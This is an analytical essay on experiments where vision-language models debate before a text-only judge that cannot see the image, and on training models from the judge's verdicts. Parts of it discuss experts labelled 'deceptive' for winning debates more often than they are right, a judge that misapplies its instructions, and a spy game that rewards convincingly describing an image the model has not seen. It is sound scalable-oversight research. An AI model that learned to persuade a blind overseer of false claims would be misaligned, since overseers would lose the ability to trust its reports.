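| | Relevance | Acceptability | Credibility | Consistency with own description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debater A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Debater B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The consistency score gives the judge information it could not have gotten from the arguments alone. Debater A's description of the image mentions clouds and sky but no vehicles, which is a good reason to doubt its count.

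But the judge misses the plainest error in the debate, which is that debater A treats two as less than one. It could have found this error without the image. Instead, it repeats debater A's conclusion and marks down acceptability because of uncertainty about whether the bicycle counts as a car. Checking the comparison would have shown that debater A's own numbers also lead to the answer "no", so the judge did not need to decide whose count was right.

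The judge also departs from its instructions. It scores each debater's premises as a group instead of one at a time. It then writes that only debater B's premises scored high in every respect, although it had just given them 2 for acceptability. Under the filtering rule, the judge should have discarded both groups, which would have left it nothing to base a verdict on. Putting a rule in the prompt does not ensure that the judge applies it, and the final letter alone would not reveal the error. The error also matters because Adhikari and Lapata later turn the judge's reasons into training text.

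The judge gave debater A the lower credibility score partly because A did not mention the tandem bicycle. But the judge knew about the bicycle only from debater B, so it treated B's unverified claim as fact and counted it against A. If B had hallucinated the bicycle and included it in both its description and its argument, the judge would have had the same grounds for every score.

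## Does the blind judge answer better than the experts it listens to?

On average, the judge answers better than the experts. Adhikari and Lapata found that it was right about 59% of the time on questions where two experts disagreed, more often than any of the four experts alone. After a debate, the judge was nearly twice as accurate as the weakest expert but only 5.5 points better than the strongest. In at least one pairing, it would have done better by always believing the better expert.

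### Accuracy where the experts disagree

The table gives averages over the three datasets and each expert's three opponents. "Alone" is how often the expert's own answer was right on the disputed questions. The next two columns give the judge's accuracy, and the last two give differences in percentage points.

| Expert | Alone | After consultancy | After debate | Debate over alone | Debate over consultancy |
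|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% | +28.6 | +12.8 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% | +21.0 | +7.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% | +13.4 | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% | +5.5 | +0.6 |

All the figures are low because at least one expert is wrong on every question in a disagreement set.

The debate column hardly varies because each debate counts towards the rows of both experts in it. An expert's gain therefore depends mostly on how weak it was to begin with. Molmo-7B-O gains 28.6 points partly because the judge also receives arguments from a better model on the other side. Replacing Molmo-7B-O with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without using a judge, would also produce a sizeable gain.

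Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the harder test. Debate adds 5.5 points over the expert's own answers but only 0.6 over consultancy. The figures in the consultancy column vary too much to be averages over both experts in each pair, so they probably show the judge's accuracy after questioning that expert. If so, questioning the best expert alone works about as well as having it debate.

Adhikari and Lapata give no confidence intervals. Qwen2.5-VL-7B took part in about 4,200 debates, so a figure near 60% would have a standard error of about 0.8 points if the debates were independent. The true error is larger because the same question can come up against two or three opponents. The 5.5-point gain is probably real, but the 0.6-point gain could easily be chance.

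However, the overseer has to know which expert to consult to get most of the benefit from consultancy. The judge's average score across the four consultants is 53.4%, about six points lower than after a debate. On tasks that people cannot check, they may also be unable to rank the experts, and debate then protects them if they pick a poor one.

### What a coin toss would score

When two experts disagree, at most one of them is right. If their accuracies on the disagreement set are a and b, a judge that picks between them by coin toss scores (a + b)/2 on average. The average of the "alone" column, with each expert weighted equally, is 42.2%, which is roughly what coin tossing would score across all the debates.

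Doubling this gives 84.3%, which is roughly how often one of the two experts was right on the disputed questions. A judge that always sided with the right expert, when there was one, would score that much without giving a third answer. Both experts were wrong on the remaining 16%.

The judge's average of 59.3% is about two fifths of the way from the coin-toss score to that ceiling. If the judge never chose a third answer, it sided with the right expert in about 70% of the debates where one expert was right, which is clearly better than chance.

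A coin toss is also too low a baseline when one expert is much better than the other. In the published MME results, Molmo-7B-O and Qwen2.5-VL-7B disagree on 670 of the 2,374 questions, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall accuracy is 12.8 points higher, a difference of about 304 questions. Because every MME answer is yes or no, exactly one of them is right on each disputed question, so Qwen2.5-VL-7B must be right on about 487 and Molmo-7B-O on about 183. A judge that always believed Qwen2.5-VL-7B would therefore score 73% on the disputed questions.

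Adhikari and Lapata use this pairing as their example of experts whose accuracy differs so much that both consultancy and debate made the answers worse. The judge must have rejected Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correct answers more often than it caught the model's mistakes. Adhikari and Lapata write that debate "consistently outperforms" individual experts, which is true of the averages in the table but not of every pairing.

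The same calculation gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B 69% on its MME disagreements with Molmo-7B-D and 66% on those with LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The judge would find these scores hard to match, since it averages 60.5% in debates involving this expert. This suggests that much of its 5.5-point gain came from the other datasets. Adhikari and Lapata single out MMMU, where all four experts score below 50%, as a dataset where the judge adds significant value. A text-only model can sometimes work out the answers to MMMU questions itself.

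### From disagreements to a whole dataset

The judge changes nothing on questions where the experts agree. The gain on a whole dataset is therefore

overall gain = share of questions in dispute × gain on those questions

Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B disagree on 216 of the 540 MathVista questions, or 40%. If debate improved on Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 5.5 points on those questions, which is its average gain, overall accuracy would rise by 2.2 points, from 70.3% to 72.5%. This calculation is only an illustration, because Adhikari and Lapata do not report the judge's accuracy on whole datasets.

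Even the larger gains over weak experts can leave accuracy below what the stronger expert achieves alone. Molmo-7B-O disagrees with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 326 MathVista questions, or 60%. Applying its average gain of 28.6 points to those questions would raise its overall accuracy from 40% to about 57%, still below the 70.3% that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores without debate.

### Winning and being right

A judge might do well on average and still be easy for some experts to mislead. To look for this, Adhikari and Lapata compare each expert's accuracy with its win rate, the share of disputed questions on which the judge ends up giving that expert's answer. For expert i with disagreement set DS, the win rate is

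ωᵢ = (number of x in DS for which y(ψₓ) = y(Mᵢ(x))) / |DS|

where y(ψₓ) is the judge's answer to question x. They call an expert "deceptive" if it wins more often than it is right. An "evasive" expert is one that is often right but fails to argue well enough to win. Neither term implies intent. An expert that sincerely describes something it hallucinated, and convinces the judge, counts as deceptive.

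In debate, experts that were right more often won more often, and a line fitted to the results lay close to ω = accuracy, where ω is the win rate. LLaVA-OneVision-7B was an exception because its win rate fell as its accuracy rose. In consultancy, win rates did not follow accuracy. Experts tended to win even when they were usually wrong, and every expert except Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell in the deceptive region of the plot. No expert was evasive under either protocol.

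The consultancy result clearly shows the risk of a judge that hears only one side, and it is consistent with the judge's low accuracy when it questioned the Molmo models. But part of the contrast with debate comes from how wins are counted. Two consultants argue in separate conversations, so both can win on the same question, while only one of two debaters can. On a set of yes/no questions, two debaters' accuracies add up to 100% and so do their win rates, so they cannot both win more often than they are right.

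A win rate that matches accuracy also does not show that the right expert is winning. Suppose an expert is right with probability a, and the judge sides with it with probability p when it is right and q when it is wrong. Then, on yes/no questions,

win rate = ap + (1 − a)q

judge's accuracy = ap + (1 − a)(1 − q)

A perfect judge has p = 1 and q = 0, which makes the win rate equal to a. But the two can also be equal when the verdicts are worthless. If two experts are each right on half of their disputed questions and the judge tosses a coin, p and q are both 0.5, and each expert's win rate is 50%, the same as its accuracy.

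On multiple-choice questions, both experts can be wrong. If the judge still picks one of them, a wrong expert wins, so some "deception" is unavoidable unless the judge is willing to reject both answers. The win rates are therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy figures.

### Is the judge really weaker than the experts?

Adhikari and Lapata dropped the preprint's claim that weaker models supervise stronger ones from the published abstract, but they still call the judges weaker in the conclusion. Yet their judge is much larger than the experts and clearly lacks only the ability to see images.

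A separate experiment gives an idea of how capable this judge is. To test systems that write detailed image captions, *MetaCaptioner* (Lei, Gao and colleagues, 2025) had text-only models answer questions from the captions. One of those models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which also judged the debates.

| | MMMU | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, reading captions only | 59.2–66.8% | 56.0–65.1% |
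| The four experts, seeing the image | 38.4–46.8% | 40.0–70.3% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Lei and colleagues used different captioning models, some of them much larger than the experts, and Adhikari and Lapata left out free-form questions. Even so, the gap on MMMU is wide enough to suggest that the judge, when given a description of the image, is better at these questions than any expert in the debates. On MathVista, the judge scores below the best two experts.

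On MMMU, the judge may be closer to a strong reasoner that relies on weaker models to describe the images than to a weak supervisor checking stronger models. This setup can still be useful, since a capable system might lack a camera, a sensor or access to a file. Experiments with less capable judges are better evidence on whether people could supervise AI systems that reason better than they do.

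### How much could the judge guess?

The figures labelled "alone" describe the experts. Adhikari and Lapata do not report how the judge does when it answers directly, so we don't know how many of the debated questions it could have got right without hearing the experts. Some other debate experiments include a similar control. For example, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate and consultancy against a baseline in which the judge sees a problem and a proposed answer but no arguments.

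Newer models can do much more with a question's text alone than models could when MathVista was new. *MathVista* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, found that the best text-only model, a version of GPT-4, answered 29.2% of the questions correctly without the images, so guessing did not seem to be much of a problem then. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave leading models questions from image benchmarks without the images. One benchmark was MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU whose makers had removed questions that text-only models could solve.

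| Model | MMMU-Pro with images | MMMU-Pro without images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% |

Random guessing would score 25% on questions with four options. Without the image, four models kept an average of 70–80% of their usual accuracy across six benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues attribute this to causes including general knowledge, clues in the wording, hidden patterns in how people or models wrote the questions, and test questions that had leaked into training data.

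The debate judge may guess less well than this. It is a smaller, older model, and it is told explicitly that it has not seen the image. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. Without that warning, the models usually wrote as if they could see a picture. Disputed questions may also be harder to guess than the average question. Only a test in which the judge answers the disagreement sets directly would show how well it guesses on them.

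*The Cost of Language* (Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test of this kind, in which two Gemini models answered 79 multiple-choice questions with and without the image. Of these, 37 came from BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, and 42 from MMBench, a more general one.

| Judge | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.7% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.0% | 44.3% |

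The blind figures are high for questions meant to test perception, but they do not measure how often such questions can be guessed in general. Paruchuri and colleagues were testing a method for making a smaller model rely less on text, and they used the correct answers to select the questions, keeping only those on which the method had turned a wrong answer into a right one. They also gave the models different reasoning settings and length limits in the two conditions, so the difference between the columns is not due to the image alone. With only 79 questions, each blind figure has a margin of error of about 11 points.

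Neither Gemini model was tested with a debate. Adding one would show how far debate moves a blind judge towards the accuracy it would reach with the image, which is what matters most for oversight when the judge lacks information. Adhikari and Lapata's judge cannot take images, so their experiment could not measure its accuracy with the image. A vision-language model could serve as the judge in all three conditions: with neither image nor debate, with only the debate, and with the image.

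Another approach is to remove the questions that need no image. Asadi and colleagues discarded every MMMU-Pro question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without seeing the image, which left 428 of 1,730. Some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses, so this also removes some questions that do need the image. But if a blind judge still did well on the remaining questions after debates, guessing would no longer be a good explanation.

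### Descriptions without a debate

The judge might answer just as well from the two experts' descriptions of the image, without a debate. Adhikari and Lapata did not test this.

Research on image captions shows that this is a serious possibility. Besides testing their own captioning system, Lei and colleagues had a small Qwen2.5-VL model, similar to the strongest debate expert, write captions for a text-only model. With these captions, the text-only model answered 50.7% of MMMU questions and 57.6% of MathVista questions correctly. Larger models working together wrote better captions, which raised the scores to 55.1% and 62.5%. *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning* (2025) makes this division of labour its method, training a vision-language model to write captions suited to the question and leaving the reasoning to a text-only model.

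Captions written for a particular question are a more relevant comparison for debate than general captions. A general description of the boat photograph may leave out the umbrellas, but the lists of relevant observations that the experts write in round one should include them. Much of the benefit of debate could come from these lists. An experimenter could test this by giving the judge both experts' lists without saying which answer each expert prefers, then measuring how much accuracy improves when the arguments and rebuttals are added. If it hardly improved, asking two models for observations relevant to the question would be enough, without a debate.

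### Four experts and a vote

Each debate uses two experts, although Adhikari and Lapata had answers from all four. They could have settled each dispute by a vote, but they do not report how well that would have worked. On a yes/no question, the other two experts either side with the same debater, giving a three-to-one majority, or split, leaving a tie that must be broken by another rule, such as following the expert with the best record.

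A vote would also require much less computation than a debate. It needs one answer from each of the two remaining experts, while a debate needs two descriptions, four statements and a verdict. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that debates become computationally demanding with larger models.

A simple vote counts a weak expert's answer as much as a strong one's, but the pattern of disagreements can help identify the weak expert. On MathVista, Molmo-7B-O disagrees with each of the other three models on more than 300 questions, while those three disagree with one another on no more than 239. This suggests, without using the correct answers, that Molmo-7B-O is probably the weakest. *WISE* (Cherian, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) builds on this kind of information. Some models propose solutions, others check them and assign weights, and a statistical method combines the answers while allowing for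 differences between the models. The paper reports accuracy 2–7% higher than earlier forms of multi-model debate and other ways of combining answers.

When experts vote, several may share a mistake and outvote the one that is right. Debate lets that expert explain its answer, so a good test of what debate adds to voting is whether the blind judge can recognise when the minority is right. The original experiment would already have produced the answers and verdicts needed for this test.

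As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the blind-judge experiment with newer vision-language models. The closest later studies instead test mainly whether a group of models answers better than one model or another group. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) compares several forms of debate on text and image tasks, and Cherian and colleagues mix text-only models with models that can process images. The results for the blind judge still come from a single set of experiments, with four small experts from 2024 and early 2025 and one judge.

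## Do models reason better after training on the judge's verdicts?

Adhikari and Lapata trained four vision-language models on text derived from the blind judge's verdicts, and each model's accuracy rose by 4.2 to 7.8 percentage points. However, two of the models improved almost as much when trained on text from consultancies, and the model that wrote all this text is more than four times the size of the models that learned from it. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from debate.

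### Turning a verdict into training text

A verdict compares two debaters, whereas a vision-language model has to answer from the image alone. Adhikari and Lapata therefore have a text-only model rewrite each verdict as a reasoning trace. They use the same 32-billion-parameter model that judged the debates. It receives the question, both experts' answers and descriptions, and the judgment. Its prompt asks it to:

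1. list the premises behind the judge's answer
2. list everything in the two descriptions that is relevant to that answer
3. keep the premises and observations that can explain the answer
4. write a detailed answer "as if you can see the image", without mentioning the debaters, the descriptions or the judgment

The question q, the image I and the trace χ form one training example (q, I; χ). The model learns to generate χ from q and I.

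Rewriting a judgment as a trace removes most signs of doubt. The judge may have only narrowly preferred one account of the umbrellas, but step 3 keeps what supports that answer, so evidence against it tends to disappear. Judgments in debates average about 730 to 760 tokens, while the traces average about 110. No step compares the trace with the image.

### Training on two datasets and testing on the third

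The training method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a model's existing weights unchanged and learns a small correction to some of them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the trained model uses

W + (α/r)BA

in its place. B has only r columns and A only r rows, and training adjusts nothing else. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains almost 17 million numbers. With r = 4, A and B together contain about 33,000. Adhikari and Lapata chose r = 4 and α = 8 because their training sets were small, and they corrected only three kinds of matrix in the part of the model that handles attention. They tried several settings but do not say which questions they used to choose between them. If they used the test questions, the reported gains are slightly too high.

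| Source of the traces | From debates | From consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 1,610 | 3,220 |
| MMMU | 2,991 | 5,978 |
| MME | 4,058 | 8,120 |

Consultancy produces about twice as many traces because each disagreement leads to one debate but two consultancies.

The same question can appear in several traces. When the four experts disagree on a yes/no question, they split three to one, which makes three disagreeing pairs, or two to two, which makes four. The 4,058 debate traces from MME therefore cover only about 1,000 to 1,350 distinct questions. The judge may also decide a question differently after different debates, in which case the model is trained on opposite answers to the same question.

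Each model was trained on debate traces from two datasets and tested on the third. For the MathVista test, for example, the training data were 7,049 traces from MME and MMMU. Memorising the judge's answers cannot raise a model's score on a dataset it was not trained on, so any gain must come from something more general, such as a better way of examining an image or presenting an answer.

### Accuracy before and after training

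Of the four models, only LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL had served as experts in the debates. The other two were Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5, which is an older and weaker model. The last column covers all three datasets together.

| Model and training | MMMU | MME | MathVista | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, untrained | 33.5% | 69.1% | 33.7% | 56.0% |
| with consultancy traces | 33.3% | 59.3% | 37.6% | 50.4% |
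| with debate traces | 36.6% | 75.4% | 44.4% | 62.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, untrained | 46.4% | 74.6% | 68.5% | 67.4% |
| with consultancy traces | 47.2% | 84.9% | 69.4% | 74.2% |
| with debate traces | 49.4% | 85.4% | 70.2% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2-VL, untrained | 44.5% | 77.5% | 56.7% | 67.1% |
| with consultancy traces | 49.9% | 88.5% | 47.6% | 74.0% |
| with debate traces | 51.1% | 87.8% | 53.0% | 74.6% |
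| Qwen2.5-VL, untrained | 46.6% | 82.9% | 70.3% | 73.0% |
| with consultancy traces | 51.1% | 87.5% | 58.5% | 75.2% |
| with debate traces | 51.9% | 87.4% | 71.5% | 77.2% |

Training on debate traces raised accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen2-VL on MathVista, where accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.0%. Training on consultancy traces raised accuracy in only eight, and three of the falls were large. LLaVA-1.5 lost 9.8 points on MME, while Qwen2-VL lost 9.1 and Qwen2.5-VL lost 11.8 on MathVista. Adhikari and Lapata write that both protocols improve on the original models, but consultancy traces made LLaVA-1.5 worse overall.

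The "All" column matches an average weighted by the number of questions, so MME has 63% of the weight. Most of the overall gain comes from MME, which contributes about 6.5 of the 7.5 points for Qwen2-VL. If the three datasets counted equally, training on debate traces would add between 3.7 and 6.7 points, and training on consultancy traces would lower Qwen2.5-VL's average from 66.6% to 65.7%.

Gains on MME are also harder to interpret because all its questions are yes/no. A model that answers "yes" too often can raise its score by answering "no" more often, even if its perception hasn't improved. Reporting how often each model answered "yes" before and after training would help rule this out.

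Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. With 540 questions, each MathVista figure has a standard error of about two points, and Qwen2.5-VL's gain of 1.2 points there amounts to six or seven questions. Across all questions, debate traces beat consultancy traces by only 1.0 point for LLaVA-OneVision and 0.6 for Qwen2-VL. Without repeated training runs, neither difference is strong evidence that debate traces are better. The 11.9-point difference for LLaVA-1.5 is too large to dismiss as chance.

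In their preprint, Adhikari and Lapata trained only LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision, neither of which was good at reasoning. The published version added Qwen2.5-VL, a harder test because its developers had already trained it on reasoning traces. Training on debate traces still improved Qwen2.5-VL, but less than it improved the other two models.

### Four in ten traces argue for a wrong answer

The judge was right on about 59% of the disputed questions, and Adhikari and Lapata made traces from all of its verdicts, right or wrong. Roughly 40% of the debate traces therefore contain a confident justification of a wrong answer, and the share is closer to 47% for consultancy. Removing these traces would require the correct answers, which the method is meant to do without.

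It is surprising that training on the judge's verdicts helps at all, and the size of the gains suggests that the models learned more than how to copy the judge's answers. Qwen2.5-VL and another expert disagreed on about 37% of questions on average, and on disputed questions the judge was 5.5 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-VL. Matching the judge on those questions, with no change on the rest, would have raised Qwen2.5-VL's overall accuracy by roughly two points, but it gained 4.2. By the same rough calculation, LLaVA-OneVision would have gained about 5 points, but it gained 7.8.

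This suggests that the models learned something besides which expert to believe. They may have learned to look more carefully at the image, as Adhikari and Lapata hope. They may also have learned a writing style that suits these benchmarks.

### What else the traces could teach

Developers often train small models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones. The models trained on traces could likewise be learning the judge's style of reasoning, which the judge would have shown even without a debate.

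The consultancy results support this explanation for some models. The same judge writes the consultancy traces, after hearing only one expert. Training on these traces produced 87% of the gain from debate traces for LLaVA-OneVision, 92% for Qwen2-VL, and about half for Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA-1.5 lost 5.6 points with consultancy traces but gained 6.3 with debate traces, so the judge's style alone does not explain its improvement. Consultancy traces contain more errors, which could partly explain the difference, but it would then be odd that the other models still improved so much.

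LLaVA-1.5 could also learn from the observations of stronger vision-language models, including Qwen2.5-VL, that the traces contain, since a weak model can improve by imitating how stronger ones describe an image. Its gain is evidence that the traces help models that took no part in the debates, but traces that Qwen2.5-VL wrote without a debate might have helped as much.

The published trace for the boat photograph gives its answer, "Yes", before its reasons. A language model writes one word after another, so reasons that come after the answer cannot affect it. If most traces have this order, the trained models may be learning to justify answers they have already given.

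The test does not settle whether the models reason better, because Adhikari and Lapata checked only whether the final answers were right, not whether the reasons the trained models wrote were true of the images. *GRPO-CARE* (2025) reports that multimodal models trained by reinforcement learning often reached correct answers through incoherent reasoning. It also hypothesizes that training on written traces produces superficial reasoning with little connection to the image. Higher accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of better reasoning than of better answers.

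### Comparisons that could isolate the effect of debate

Several extra training runs could distinguish between these explanations. Each would use the same images, the same number of traces and the same model to write the traces.

- **Descriptions only.** The judge reads both experts' descriptions and answers without a debate. If training on these traces works as well, the arguments add nothing.
- **One expert's answer.** The text-only model rewrites Qwen2.5-VL's own answer in the style of a trace. This would measure the effect of the style and of imitating a good expert.
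- **Reversed verdicts.** On yes/no questions, the text-only model argues for whichever answer the judge rejected. If models still improve, they cannot be learning much from the judge's decisions.
- **Correct traces only.** Removing traces with wrong answers would show how much harm they do. Researchers would use the correct answers for this test but not in the method itself.
- **Human labels.** The text-only model explains the known correct answer. Without this run, nobody can tell how close the judge's verdicts come to replacing human labels.

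Other work on training without labels includes similar controls. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes one in which a model trains on its own most common answers, but wrong answers get zero weight. This separates the damage done by wrong labels from other causes of failure.

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compares training on labels from debate with training on correct answers, using text-only models and two sets of mathematics problems. Several models discussed each problem, and their majority answer served as the label. Training on these labels worked about as well as training on the correct answers, and often better. This is encouraging for debate as a source of training data, but there was no judge, and nothing was hidden from any of the models.

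### Is the method unsupervised?

The preprint by Adhikari and Lapata was subtitled "An Unsupervised Multimodal Approach". The published version drops the subtitle, though its conclusion still refers to instilling reasoning in an unsupervised manner. The term "unsupervised" is fair if it means only that no correct answers to the training questions entered the training data.

In a wider sense, the method depends on a lot of supervision. People wrote many of the benchmark questions and answer options. The experts got much of their skill at answering such questions from earlier training on large amounts of labelled data, and the judge learned to reason from a larger model. If the experts' skill depends on earlier human labels for similar tasks, the experiment provides little evidence about tasks that people could never have labelled.

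Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Post-Training for Multi-Modal LLM Reasoning via GRPO*, define "unsupervised" more strictly. They exclude methods supervised by an external model from their comparison, which would rule out the debate method because it uses a 32-billion-parameter judge. "Label-free" describes the debate method better, provided the term refers only to the last stage of training. Wei and colleagues recommend training on labelled data first even for their own method, which uses no outside model.

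### Rewarding the most common answer

The method of Wei and colleagues rewards a model for agreeing with itself. The model answers the same question several times, and its most common answer becomes the label. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it does not. A reinforcement-learning algorithm called GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

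Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If seven of ten answers to a geometry problem are "12", the average reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.46. Each "12" then has an advantage of about +0.65 and each other answer about −1.53, whether or not 12 is correct.

This works if the most common answer is usually right. On a yes/no question that the model gets right 70% of the time, a strict majority of ten independent answers is right about 85% of the time. If the model is right only 30% of the time, the figure drops to about 5%. The benefit of voting depends on the model's accuracy on each question, not its average over a dataset, so a model that is right on 70% of questions but always repeats its answer to a given question gains nothing.

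Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three sets of mathematics questions with images, hiding the correct answers, and tested it on four other benchmarks. The last column shows the result of GRPO training that used the correct answers.

| Training questions | Before | Majority-vote reward | Correct-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 49.47% | 51.23% | 53.22% |
| GeoQA | 49.47% | 51.97% | 51.65% |
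| MMR1 | 49.47% | 53.17% | 53.17% |

On two of the three training sets, training on the model's own majority answers worked as well as training on the correct answers. The debate study does not make this comparison.

Wei and colleagues also trained the model to copy its own responses that reached the majority answer, a method closer in form to training on traces. This added at most half a point. The result fits the idea that the debate traces helped partly because another, larger model wrote them, though the two experiments used different training questions and benchmarks.

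The majority-vote reward failed on a set of questions chosen because the model rarely answered them correctly. Average accuracy fell from 49.47% to 44.11%, as training reinforced the model's mistakes.

Text-only models trained on majority votes can lose almost all their accuracy. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a small model trained with a majority-vote reward ended up answering "1" to almost every problem. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar collapse on difficult competition problems, where the majority answer was almost always wrong from the start. The model's answers became more consistent as its accuracy fell to zero.

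Debate might do better on such questions. On average, Adhikari and Lapata's experts were wrong on most of the questions they disagreed on, so a single model's favourite answer would often have been a poor label. A judge who hears from a second model can choose an answer that the first would never have given. The judge also stayed fixed and the models were trained only once, so no model could influence the labels for its own next round of training. Using the trained models as experts in new debates would create that feedback loop.

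### A game with a known answer

Another way to train without human labels is to set a task whose answer is known in advance. *Vision-Zero* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the party game "Who Is the Spy". Four civilians see the same image, and the spy sees a blank one. Over two rounds, the players take turns giving clues about the image, which everyone reads. The spy has to work out what the image shows from the others' clues and sound as if it can see it. The civilians then vote on who the spy is.

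The votes determine the rewards for the clues. Let v be the number of votes for the spy, c the average number of votes for a civilian and cᵢ the number for civilian i. With the settings that Wang and colleagues used, the rewards are

spy: −0.1 × (v − c)

civilian i: 0.025 × (v − c) − 0.1 × (cᵢ − c)

If three civilians vote for the spy and the fourth votes for another civilian, v is 3 and c is 0.25. The spy receives −0.275, the civilian who got a vote receives slightly less than zero, and the other three civilians receive about 0.094 each. The rewards add up to zero, as in debate.

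Models receive a separate reward for voting. A correct vote earns 1, a wrong one −1 and admitting uncertainty −0.5. The game's software records who received the blank image, so these rewards are always accurate, unlike rewards based on a majority vote or a judge's verdict.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on six reasoning and mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.1% to 44.5% after it played the game with 1,000 ordinary images. Four versions of the same model that other developers had trained on human-labelled data scored between 39.5% and 42.9%. The game also raised scores on some perception tests, but by less.

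The training alternates between giving clues and voting. When Wang and colleagues trained only the clue-giving, progress stopped early. They explain that the reward for clues depends on the votes, so players learn nothing useful when voters cannot tell the spy from the civilians. Judges in debates could limit what debaters learn in the same way.

The spy's role raises a concern about hallucination, because a model playing it earns reward by describing an image it has never seen and convincing models that have seen it. Wang and colleagues find that the skills carry over to ordinary benchmarks, but the same practice might make a model more convincing when it argues before a blind judge about something that is not in the image.

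### Why the gains cannot be ranked

All three studies tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVista, which seems to allow a direct comparison.

| Source of the training signal | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate verdicts | 70.3% | 71.5% | +1.2 |
| Majority vote, MMR1 questions | 66.3% | 72.9% | +6.6 |
| Spy game, ordinary images | 68.2% | 73.1% | +4.9 |

But the two papers' scores for the same untrained model differ by four points. The difference is larger on MMMU, where Adhikari and Lapata report 46.6% and Wang and colleagues report 54.3%. Adhikari and Lapata left out questions with free-form answers, and prompts and scoring may also have differed. The training data differed too, since the majority-vote model was trained on mathematics questions, while the debate traces for this test came from MME and MMMU. The table therefore doesn't show that voting or games work better than debate.

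There is a fairer comparison for some of the newer methods, most of which also let models write their own questions. In He, Huang and colleagues' *VisPlay* (2025), one model acts as both questioner and solver. The questioner gets the highest reward when the solver is least sure of its answer, and the solver learns from its own majority answers. In *V-Zero* (2026), the questioner gives a quick answer along with each question, and a question counts as more useful if the solver reaches a different answer after reasoning. *RISE* (2026) adds a supervisor that checks the questions and the labels.

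Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, compared six methods on three sizes of a newer model, Qwen3-VL, using ten benchmarks. EvoLMM rewards agreement among five answers, and iReasoner adds a reward for agreement between reasoning steps. VISE rewards a model for locating the same object after a known change to the image. The sixth method, VQS, is their own. The figures are average gains in percentage points, and 2B, 4B and 8B are model sizes in billions of parameters.

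| Method | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisPlay | +0.26 | −0.23 | +0.21 |
| EvoLMM | +0.32 | +0.19 | +0.28 |
| iReasoner | +0.45 | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Vision-Zero | +0.78 | +0.49 | +0.65 |
| VISE | +1.01 | +1.04 | +0.66 |
| VQS | +3.18 | +2.32 | +2.43 |

Vision-Zero gained less than one point here, compared with 3.4 in its original test, though the benchmarks were different. A method's gains on one model may largely disappear on a newer one, so the debate results for models from 2023 to early 2025 may not hold for current models. The large lead for VQS comes from its own developers' experiment and needs independent confirmation.

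In VQS, the model first turns the image into a structured record, such as a list of objects with their colours and positions. A fixed program, rather than the model, then writes a question from the record and computes the answer. If the record lists one mug, the answer to "How many mugs are there?" is 1, even if the model would usually say 2 when asked directly. The model also checks the facts behind each answer against the image, one at a time. A filter then removes questions that the model can usually answer without the image, which would also have been useful in the debate experiment.

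Heakl and colleagues had people check the labels for 500 questions. They found errors in 24% of majority-vote labels, 18% of labels chosen by a model acting as judge, and 6% of VQS labels. The debate verdicts were wrong more often, but they covered only questions on which two experts disagreed, which are likely to be harder.

Label errors did matter in this experiment. When Heakl and colleagues skipped the training that made the records more accurate, about 13% of the computed answers were wrong, and the smallest model finished at 58.0%, below the 59.2% it scored before training. Models trained on debate traces improved even though the share of wrong answers was three times as high. The two methods use wrong answers differently, since VQS rewards only an exact match, while a trace with a wrong answer may still contain true observations. Still, the contrast is another reason to suspect that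 the debate-trained models gained more from how the traces were written than from the judge's choice of winner.

*Timbre* (2026) warns that consistency checks can also mislead when images are involved. A correct answer should stay the same after a harmless change to the image, but a crop, for example, may remove the evidence that the question depends on. None of the six methods that Heakl and colleagues compared uses a debate or a blind judge, so debate traces remain untested on the same models and benchmarks.

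## Can a judge check what debaters say about an image?

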